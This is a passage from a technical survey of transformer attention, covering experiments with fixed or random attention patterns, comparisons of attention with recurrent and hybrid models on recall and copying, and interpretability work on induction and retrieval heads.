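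MixiT did at least as well as the standard model on the last three tasks. Both numbers in the addition task have ten digits, so the digits to combine are always in the same places. For reviews, Dong and colleagues suggest that the words as a whole usually reveal the sentiment, without the model having to retrieve any particular detail. Memorising arbitrary associations hardly depended on data-dependent weights either. In small models, Frozen-QK stored 2.25 bits per trained parameter and MixiT stored 2.18. The standard model stored 2.98, so training the query and key matrices helped. Freezing the feed-forward layers instead reduced storage much further, to 1.13.

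Language modelling falls between these extremes. Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive with the standard model. If their figures are natural logarithms, Frozen-QK's perplexity is 12% higher than the standard model's on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and 34% higher on Wikitext. Training the query and key matrices therefore helps, but MixiT does much worse than Frozen-QK, with a perplexity 2.6 to 2.8 times the standard model's.

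### How a model with random matrices learns where to look

Training can change where a head attends even if its query and key matrices stay random, because each attention score depends on the residual stream vectors at the two positions as well as on W_Q W_Kᵀ. Training can change those vectors through the token embeddings, the feed-forward layers, and the value and output matrices of earlier heads.

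For example, suppose W_Q W_Kᵀ is fixed at random values, with rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3). Token B has the vector (1, 0) and token C has (0, 1). If token A's vector is (1, −1), its scores are −1.5 for B and −1.3 for C. If we ignore the division by √d and all other positions, A gives B a weight of 0.45 and C a weight of 0.55. If training moves A's vector to (0.5, 2) while the random matrix stays fixed, the scores become 4.25 for B and 0.1 for C, and B gets 98% of the weight.

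This way of learning is more constrained because the same vectors have to work for every head in the layer and also carry the information needed for prediction. That may be why Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the lists grew longer. Still, a two-layer Frozen-QK model learned an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer used the first head's output to find the right symbol.

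Dong and colleagues also prove that one attention layer with random query and key matrices, followed by a feed-forward layer, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, as long as each output depends only on the current and earlier positions. The proof sets no limit on the number of heads and doesn't show that training would find the right parameters. Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT lacks this ability because its mixing is linear. But MixiT's feed-forward layers are nonlinear, and a wide enough one could in principle recover the individual tokens from a fixed mixture. MixiT's failure at retrieval is therefore better evidence about what such models learn in practice than about what they could represent.

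MixiT also differs from Frozen-QK in that its patterns are random, so they don't give more weight to nearby words. It also uses learned position vectors, while the other models use rotary encodings. A fairer test of data dependence would learn a good pattern during training and apply that same pattern to every input.

### Trained patterns that ignore the input

*Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) tests whether the averaging must depend on the input. It trains models with 500 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, keeping the number of parameters equal across versions. One version computes queries and keys from a fixed piece of web text and values from the actual input. Training can adjust the query and key matrices, but every input gets the same attention pattern. Another version replaces the web text with fixed random vectors.

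Another variant computes queries and keys from the embeddings of the input tokens in every layer. Its attention weights change with the input, but the content of a token's query and key doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The last variant processes each position separately, with no mixing.

Each design appeared either in every layer or in every other layer, with standard attention in the rest. The short tasks are seven sets of questions on subjects such as science and common sense, and random guessing averages 39.9% on them. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The passages were chosen so that people can guess this word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone.

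| Design | Short tasks | LAMBADA | Wikitext perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 51.9% | 22.9% | 38.1 |
| **In every layer** | | | |
| Fixed pattern from web text | 50.0% | 1.4% | 79.1 |
| Fixed pattern from random vectors | 48.0% | 1.3% | 84.8 |
| Queries and keys from embeddings | 49.4% | 3.3% | 79.9 |
| No mixing | 40.0% | 0.0% | 993.5 |
| **In alternate layers** | | | |
| Fixed pattern from web text | 52.6% | 20.3% | 38.5 |
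| Fixed pattern from random vectors | 49.8% | 22.0% | 39.3 |
| Queries and keys from embeddings | 51.8% | 23.8% | 38.7 |
| No mixing | 48.7% | 20.8% | 45.8 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that models can manage with much less data dependence, especially if some layers keep it. When every layer uses fixed patterns, their results support this only on the short tasks, and less strongly than they suggest. They report that the fixed-pattern models keep over 92% of the standard model's average accuracy. By the same measure, the model without mixing keeps 77%, though it does no better than guessing. Counting only accuracy above the guessing level, the fixed-pattern models keep 68% with random vectors and 84% with web text.

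On BoolQ, one of the short tasks, the web-text version beat the standard model by 59.0% to 56.6%. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%, so the difference is probably not a sign of better understanding.

On the other two measures, the fixed patterns more than doubled Wikitext perplexity and reduced LAMBADA accuracy from 22.9% to less than 2%. Models with fixed patterns also benefited less from distant text. As the available context grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens, the standard model's perplexity fell by 45%, compared with 21% for either fixed pattern. The last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, lowered perplexity by 9% for the standard model but by only about 2% for the others.

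Both fixed-pattern models had trained under this restriction from the start, so unfamiliarity can't explain their losses. This weakens Hassid and colleagues' explanation for the poor results on hidden words, though their encoders could also see the text after each gap.

### What the standard layers contribute

Alternating fixed-pattern layers with standard attention layers recovered most of the lost performance. Perplexity came within about 3% of the standard model's, and LAMBADA accuracy rose above 20%. Xue and colleagues see this as a sign that the two kinds of layer work together.

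Alternating standard layers with layers that do no mixing gives 20.8% on LAMBADA, about the same as with fixed patterns. The standard layers alone can therefore account for the recovery on that task. Fixed patterns do help with general prediction, lowering Wikitext perplexity from 45.8 to about 39.

Xue and colleagues also removed the non-standard layers from the trained hybrids, and performance collapsed, even in the hybrid without mixing. They take this as evidence that those layers contribute, but it shows only that the trained models had come to depend on the layers, whether or not the layers mixed positions.

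A model may need standard attention in only a few layers. With standard attention in six of its 24 layers and random-vector patterns in the rest, the model reached a Wikitext perplexity of around 40. When only the last layer, or only the first and last, used standard attention, LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero, though the model still did well on other measures.

The embedding-based version shows that the way the weights depend on the input matters too. It computed queries and keys from embeddings in every layer, so its weights depended on which tokens were present, but its LAMBADA accuracy was only 3.3%. A key made from an embedding contains no information about the preceding token, so a head can't use such keys to find the word that followed the previous mention of a name.

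Frozen-QK is the opposite case: its queries and keys contain information from context, but the matrices that produce them are random. Its perplexity rose by between 12% and 34%, while perplexity roughly doubled in the embedding-based version. The two studies used different model sizes and data, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that contextual information in the queries and keys matters more than training the matrices.

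### Fixing some heads partway through training

Fixing individual heads is a milder change than fixing whole layers. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model normally for the first half of its run. They then measured how much each head's pattern varied between texts, fixed the least variable heads to their average patterns, and continued training, which still updated those heads' value and output matrices.

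Fixing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77%, and fixing 50% raised it by 2.5%. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.0%. Storing the fixed patterns as a preference for certain positions plus a preference for certain distances barely changed the result. Training the patterns further barely helped, but random patterns of the same form did worse than averages taken from the trained model.

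When heads are fixed, the rest of the network needs time to adjust. Fixing 25% of the heads between a quarter and three-fifths of the way through training made results about 0.7% worse, but fixing them after training made results 8.2% worse. Hassid and colleagues gave their models no time to adapt, so they were probably right that part of the loss on hidden words came from the sudden change. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that adaptation can't recover all of that loss when every head is fixed.

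It also matters which heads are fixed. Fixing a random half of the heads raised perplexity by 3.6%, compared with 2.5% for the least variable half. The least variable heads were mostly in earlier layers and spread their attention weight widely, giving 19% of it to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers.

These losses are small mostly because the model can do without the heads that were given fixed patterns. When Li and colleagues removed the same half of the heads altogether and continued training, perplexity rose by only 3.0%. The small losses therefore don't show that a fixed pattern can replace a typical head.

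Fixed heads can still be useful for retrieval. After further training on lists of eight pairs, the model with 25% of its heads fixed found the right item in lists of 64 pairs 54.4% of the time, compared with 26.2% to 29.0% for models with ordinary attention or with heads removed. This doesn't contradict MixiT's failure, because the model's other heads still computed their weights from the input. The benefit was less consistent when Li and colleagues fixed the heads only after the model had learned the retrieval task.

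### Tasks that need data-dependent weights

Fixed weights are enough when the useful positions are the same for every input, as in adding numbers of a set length, or when the exact position of words matters little, as in judging whether a review is positive. A model needs input-dependent weights when it has to find a position by its content. The clearest cases are looking up the symbol paired with a given one and completing a passage with a word from much earlier. Predicting ordinary text involves both kinds of task, which fits the intermediate results on language modelling.

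The same division appears during training. Adler and colleagues computed the average attention between each pair of token types over a corpus, such as the average weight that "was" gives to "October", and replaced every head's attention with these averages. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, this did not change the loss on real text early in training. A gap between the original and altered models' losses opened around the time the models began to copy patterns from earlier in the same text, and it widened as training went on. Until then, the models seem to have used attention only for general statistics about which words go together.

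It is less clear how these findings change with scale. The encoder tests used inputs of at most 256 tokens and a classifier that could use every layer, which probably made fixed patterns look better than they would in a model that writes long texts. Dong and colleagues also used 256-token sequences for language modelling. Xue and colleagues repeated part of their test at a scale of 1.7 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. Using random-vector patterns in every layer still cut LAMBADA accuracy from 28.9% to 3.8%.

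Hassid and colleagues found that stronger models lost more from fixed patterns, but Li and colleagues measured slightly smaller losses in their larger model. At a context length of 8,000 tokens, fixing 25% of the heads led to a loss of 0.58% in the model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% in the one with 1 billion. The larger model was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance. The two findings may also both be correct, because Li and colleagues let their models adapt and fixed only the least variable heads.

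## How does attention connect distant positions, compared with recurrent models?

Recurrent networks can also carry information across a long text. If the network's fixed-size state retains a name from the first page, that name can still affect a prediction on the third. The usual argument for attention in 2017 was that it connects distant words in fewer steps, but early experiments gave this little support. Another argument, about memory, has held up better and helps explain why many recent models combine attention and recurrent layers.

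### The path-length argument

Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by the longest path between any two positions. In an attention layer, position 500 can attend directly to position 2, so the path has one step. In a recurrent layer, information from position 2 has to pass through 498 updates to reach position 500.

The training signal takes the same path backwards. Training computes how a small change at position 2 would affect the error at position 500, and in a recurrent network this means multiplying the effects of all the updates in between. If each update passes on 90% of a change, 100 updates pass on about 0.003% of it, and the network learns very little from the connection. If each update enlarges the change by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold over 100 updates, which makes training unstable. The LSTM, a recurrent network common at the time, has gates that can keep the factor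 for each update close to 1. If each update passes on 99.9% of a change, about 90% of it remains after 100 updates.

A single attention step can lose information too. It multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a value with a weight of 0.001 has little influence on the output and receives little training signal.

### What the short path costs

For a text of n tokens and vectors of width D, Vaswani and colleagues give these orders of growth:

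| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | n² × D | n × D² |
| Steps that must run one after another | 1 | n |
| Longest path between two positions | 1 | n |

By this count, attention needs about a tenth of the computation of a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence with D = 512, but almost 200 times as much for a text of 100,000 tokens. The actual reduction on short texts is smaller, because the count leaves out the multiplications by the query, key and value matrices, which also grow with n × D².

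The difference in the second row mattered a lot for training because graphics processors work best when they can process all positions at once. Modern recurrent models have largely removed this disadvantage by using updates that are linear in the state, which allows parallel training. Their computation still grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Recurrent models also need far less memory when they generate text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage per layer for a 7-billion-parameter model with about 32,000 tokens in context. Full attention needs 512 MiB for its keys and values, or 128 MiB if groups of heads share them. A layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, needs 1.05 MiB however long the text is.

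### Early tests on subject-verb agreement

If shorter paths make distant connections easier to learn, transformers should be better than recurrent models at making a verb agree with a distant subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to match "keys", although the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested an LSTM on natural English sentences of this kind in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016). It made errors in 17% of cases when four nouns that differed in number from the subject stood between the subject and the verb.

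Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, trained LSTMs and small transformers of two to four layers on the same data. Some models learned to predict the next word, and others learned to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. The LSTMs did better at both tasks, and their lead grew with the distance between subject and verb and with the number of misleading nouns. Some attention heads in the transformer's upper layers often gave their largest weight to the subject, but did so less often when it was further away. Tran and colleagues suggest that an LSTM is forced to learn the text's structure because it has to compress the text into one vector.

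Tang, Müller and colleagues tested the argument on English-to-German translation in *Why Self-Attention?* (2018). Each test item paired a correct German sentence with a copy whose verb did not agree with its subject in number, and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows accuracy when more than ten words separated subject and verb. The second column comes from a rerun in which the models shared most other design features, such as several attention layers and the same kind of feed-forward layer.

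| Model | Original comparison | Matched designs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| Recurrent network | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.9% | 85.0% |

A stronger recurrent model scored 96.3% in the original comparison and matched or beat the transformer at distances of 13 words or more. The convolutional network combines neighbouring words layer by layer, which gives it shorter paths between distant words than the recurrent network has. It still did much worse, partly because its view covered only 16 tokens. Widening the view to 48 tokens raised its accuracy to 91.3%, still below the recurrent network's.

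Tang and colleagues also reproduced Tran and colleagues' ranking with similar settings and little training data. A transformer with two heads scored 71.9%, compared with 77.7% for the recurrent network. Eight heads raised the transformer's score to 75.3%, so the small number of heads explains only part of its poor result.

Neither study shows that path length is irrelevant. The recurrent translation systems had attention from the German output to the English source, so they could look up the English subject in one step. Subject-verb agreement is also an easy test of memory, because the model only has to store whether the subject was singular or plural, and a state with hundreds of numbers can keep that for 20 words.

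Transformers soon caught up on this task. *Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly and reached 99.2% on Linzen and colleagues' data, about the same as the 99.18% of the best LSTM with attention. Harder sentences nest one subject-verb pair inside another. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that transformers' accuracy on such sentences dropped sharply in 2022 tests when three extra words separated the inner subject from its verb. Lampinen pointed out in 2024 that human participants receive instructions before such tests, and a large model then outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. These results show that transformers can handle agreement well, but not that short paths are the reason.

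### What a fixed-size state can hold

In a better test, the model can't predict which information it will need. Suppose a text lists the pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2, and the model must then give the number paired with C. This task is called associative recall. The question could be about any of the five letters, so a recurrent model's state must contain all five pairs before the question appears. An attention layer keeps a separate key and value for every position and computes its weights only when the question appears.

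When a recurrent model's state is crowded, the stored items can interfere with each other. Linear attention, one of the simplest modern recurrent designs, leaves out the softmax. It multiplies each value by its key, adds the result to the state, and retrieves a value by taking the dot product of the query and the state. Let the keys for A, B and C be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with values 4, 3 and 6. After the first two pairs, the state is 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), which correctly returns 4 for A and 3 for B. Adding 6 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the state to (7.6, 7.8), and all three answers are wrong because C's key overlaps with the other two.

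DeltaNet reduces this interference by correcting the state. The state (4, 3) already returns 4.8 for C, so DeltaNet writes only the missing 1.2, which changes the state to (4.72, 3.96).

| Query | Correct value | Linear attention | DeltaNet | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7.60 | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 7.80 | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| C | 6 | 10.80 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last column uses the same keys but multiplies all scores by 40, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match. DeltaNet gets the newest pair right and makes smaller errors on the others, but a state of two numbers can't store three unrelated values this way. Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that lets old content fade. Kimi Delta Attention, used in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), lets different rows of the state fade at different rates. These changes make better use of the state, but its capacity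 is still limited.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a general version of this limit for copying. A state of k bits can take only 2^k different values. If two texts leave the model in the same state, it will produce the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. Copying a random string of 300 letters therefore requires a state of about 1,410 bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has far more, 32,000 bits, which is enough in principle for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The theorem doesn't determine whether recurrent models can learn to copy texts of moderate length, so we need experiments.

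### How much of the perplexity gap comes from recall?

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They compared attention with several designs that need less computation, mostly gated convolutions, which combine positions using filters that stay fixed after training. One of the designs, RWKV, is usually classed as a recurrent network.

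To find the tokens that require recall, they looked for pairs of consecutive tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but were rare in the training data. For example, if "Tim Rice" occurs twice, a model can predict the second "Rice" by looking up what followed "Tim" the first time. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives perplexities for the models with roughly 125 to 170 million parameters.

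| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| RWKV | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| H3 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88% |
| Convolution without gates | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 | 40% |

Recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap on average across the models, but the share varied widely. RWKV and Hyena predicted other tokens slightly better than attention did, while the ungated convolution was worse on both kinds of token. Making the models larger helped less than adding attention. On recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size.

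Earlier tests did not reveal the problem because they included only one question per text, at a fixed place, and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues used 8,192 tokens and several questions at varying distances. Two-layer attention models with vectors of width 64 solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens, while gated convolutions needed vectors at least as wide as the text was long.

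Sorting tokens by repetition shows where the gap lies, but repeated tokens may differ from others in more than the need for recall. So Arora and colleagues also added attention to a simple gated convolution model with about 350 million parameters. Without attention, this model had a perplexity of 11.01, compared with 9.44 for the attention model. Adding three attention layers lowered it to 8.59. Perplexity was 9.54 when those layers worked only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, and 12.94 when they worked at randomly chosen tokens. This supports the recall explanation more strongly and fits the earlier finding that fixed patterns are worst at retrieval.

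### Copying, and asking the question first

That comparison used fixed filters, so it doesn't show how well a recurrent model does when its updates depend on the input. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba, a state-space model with such updates, with transformers of about the same size, 160 million parameters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a position scheme designed for the task copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. Other transformers declined more gradually than Mamba, and those with rotary encodings did worse than those with some other schemes.

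Another of their experiments tests whether the order of text and question matters. The model receives a string and a short sequence from it, and must produce the letters that follow that sequence in the string. When the sequence came after the string, transformers trained on strings of up to 30 letters lost little accuracy at 100, while the recurrent models did poorly beyond 30. When the sequence came first, the recurrent models handled the longer strings perfectly and beat some of the transformers, because they needed to keep only the short sequence in their state and could ignore everything that didn't match. The content to retrieve was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that recurrent models struggle because they have to store text before knowing what will be needed.

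The transformers seem to find their place in the text they are copying by matching the last few letters, so they made more errors when a sequence of five or more letters occurred twice, followed by different letters each time.

The difference also appeared in pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia models of the same size. In copying tests, shuffling the words, which makes a text harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than the transformers. But the largest Mamba models copied worse than the smallest transformer even though their state had enough bits to store the texts, so limited capacity doesn't explain the whole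 difference. The recurrent models also seem to use their capacity less effectively.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent models use attention in only some layers, which gives them most of the memory savings and keeps the ability to look things up. Qwen3.5, Olmo Hybrid and AliceAI-Foundation-80B have three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Granite 4.0-H has attention in 4 of its 40 layers.

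*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied this ratio. Language modelling performance hardly changed, but scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests, rose as the share of attention layers grew. Purely recurrent models scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, depending on the design, and a model with only full attention scored about 0.42. Most designs approached or exceeded that score with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The best purely recurrent models are thus not far behind on this measure, but the choice of recurrent design matters much more without attention.

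Ablations confirm that the attention layers in hybrid models perform retrieval. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off attention in two families of hybrids, RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Keeping just 15% of the attention heads left accuracy nearly perfect. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid trained to imitate a small Llama model. Removing its heads one at a time showed that 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with only 5 of the 492 state-space heads.

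In at least some hybrids, retrieval also depends on the recurrent layers, contrary to Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that it depends exclusively on attention. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B lists of eight pairs such as "mango=wood", each followed by a question about one of the pairs. Switching off the model's first three recurrent layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, although all the attention layers were intact. They also took two prompts that had the same list but asked about different words, and copied the output of one block of recurrent layers, at the last position only, from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. The recurrent layers had supplied the information from which the next attention layer formed its query.

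Switching off that same block did not lower accuracy. The next attention layer's weight on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has less of this redundancy, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13%. These results come from short artificial lists, so we can't infer from them how the work is divided in ordinary text.

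Recurrent layers may also add abilities that attention lacks. A layer that updates its state at every token is suited to tracking a quantity that keeps changing, such as whether a light is on after a long series of switch presses. Olmo Hybrid uses an extended version of Gated DeltaNet that can reverse the sign of a stored value, so each press can flip it. The versions in Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear lack this extension. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can represent some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can represent alone, though such proofs don't show that training on ordinary text produces these solutions. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) also uses attention for retrieval and recurrence for tracking a changing state.

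The largest close comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, both with about 7 billion parameters. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, the hybrid scored 92.8 and Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at a length of 4,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9. The released hybrid, whose developers also removed its rotary position encodings, scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens. However, in three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers, each position can attend only to nearby tokens, and the hybrid replaces exactly these layers with recurrent ones. The comparison therefore shows that recurrent layers can be better than short-window attention when both models keep the same share of full-attention layers.

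The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) compares a full-attention model with a hybrid that combines linear layers with a few attention layers. When the models had to retrieve several facts hidden in a long text, the hybrid scored 99.38 and the full-attention model 95.62. A few attention layers therefore seem to be enough for simple lookups, but the scores are too high for the test to show much about harder kinds of retrieval.

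## How do attention heads find and copy something said earlier in a text?

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This requires carrying the name from the first sentence to the end of the second. Copying the name is easy, because an attention head can write the value of whatever token it attends to, but finding the right token is harder. If a head at the last position simply matched identical words, it would attend to the first "Aunt" and copy "Aunt" again instead of the word after it, "Sally".

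### An induction head, step by step

Transformers often do this with two attention heads in different layers, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described in two-layer models. The head in the earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. At "Sally", it adds something like "preceded by Aunt" to the residual stream, and at the full stop it adds "preceded by Sally".

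The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second "Aunt", its query matches keys that contain "preceded by Aunt", and only "Sally" has such a key. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has 14 tokens. If "Sally" has a score of 6 and the other 13 tokens have scores of 0, softmax gives "Sally" 97% of the weight. The OV circuit then copies "Sally" into the stream at the second "Aunt", which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

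The same mechanism can be written with the matrices from the earlier sections. Let xⱼ be the residual stream at position j before the earlier head acts, and let W_V′ and W_O′ be that head's value and output matrices. If it attends only to the previous token, the induction head's key at position j is

kⱼ = (xⱼ + xⱼ₋₁ W_V′ W_O′) W_K

Leaving out the division by √d and whatever the earlier head adds to the query, the score that position i gives to position j is

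xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ + xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ (W_V′ W_O′)ᵀ xⱼ₋₁ᵀ

The term with xⱼ compares the current token with the token at position j. The term with xⱼ₋₁ compares the current token with the one just before position j, and this term dominates in an induction head. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so the head can continue a random sequence that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of another mechanism for induction heads in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then attends to the position right after it.

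### How much do induction heads contribute?

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. They propose that these heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measure this as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

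"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By about 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4, which corresponds to a perplexity about a third lower at the later token, and it stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Some predictions got worse, as expected from heads that copy. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

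Timing alone isn't enough to tell whether induction heads caused the improvement, since other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers might have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head used a blend of neighbouring keys, s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, with a trained number s between 0 and 1. The blend makes the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise showed little of, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training.

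The strongest evidence came from small models without feed-forward layers, where ablating (removing) the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, and they say they have only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models had to learn the regularities of synthetic token sequences from the prompt. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance level, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. Induction heads were therefore necessary for this task in the smaller models, but because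 the task was built on repeated patterns, the results don't show how much of in-context learning these heads provide in ordinary text.

### What the heads match in the Aunt Sally prompt

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Aunt Sally prompt. They described the residual stream in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent recognisable properties. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of query and key features.

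The heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combined a preference for names in general with a preference for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads most responsible for the link, about 3–10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" from those heads' keys only. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The intervention didn't change the OV circuits, so the heads could still copy the name but evidently needed the feature to find it.

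Changing a single head would probably have shown much less. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, fewer than half as many interventions had the same effect.

The earlier step was also more specific than in the standard account. The heads that carried "Aunt" forward to the first "Sally" mainly matched a first name in the query with a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. They may also use position, but the analysis left out positional information.

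An attention score adds up many such matches, which together can distinguish Aunt Sally from an Uncle Bob in the same text when a match on "name of aunt or uncle" alone couldn't. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". In this example, Kamath and colleagues found that "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, as in a textbook induction head, and that the aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key also matched each other. This evidence is detailed but covers only a few short prompts in one model, and the same heads may do other things elsewhere.

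### Fuzzy induction

A head that can match on properties as well as on exact words can continue a pattern that has never appeared in the same form. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. They gave it lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though only "grey bird" shares a word with it. The head also passed the test for literal induction on random tokens.

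*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches by rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The strongest query feature represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the strongest key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break just as a literal induction head would, so only the matching is fuzzy.

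That division may not hold for every fuzzy head. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that attends from a word in a translation to the word in the original sentence that should be translated next. On repeated random tokens, it scored 0.85 for attending to the right place but only 0.20 for copying, while a literal copying head scored 0.75 and 0.89. A translation head has to help produce a different word from the one it attends to, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

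Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, words in different languages, and "aunt" with "uncle". Fuzzy matching was more common in the middle layers, and literal copying in the early ones. The usual test for induction heads can miss the fuzzy ones because it checks only for repeated tokens. The evidence for the rhyme example comes from breaking down the head's scores and outputs. Luger and colleagues report no ablation showing that the poem's continuation depends on this head.

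### Retrieval heads

A model answering a question about a long document can't always find the answer by looking for a repeated phrase, because the last words of the question may not appear near the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a test called needle in a haystack to look for the heads that find the answer. They inserted an unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long text and asked the model a question about the needle. A head counts as copying a token if, while the model generates that token, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

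Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They call a head a retrieval head if its average is at least 0.1. In models from four families, only about 3–6% of heads reached this threshold, and 45–73% scored zero.

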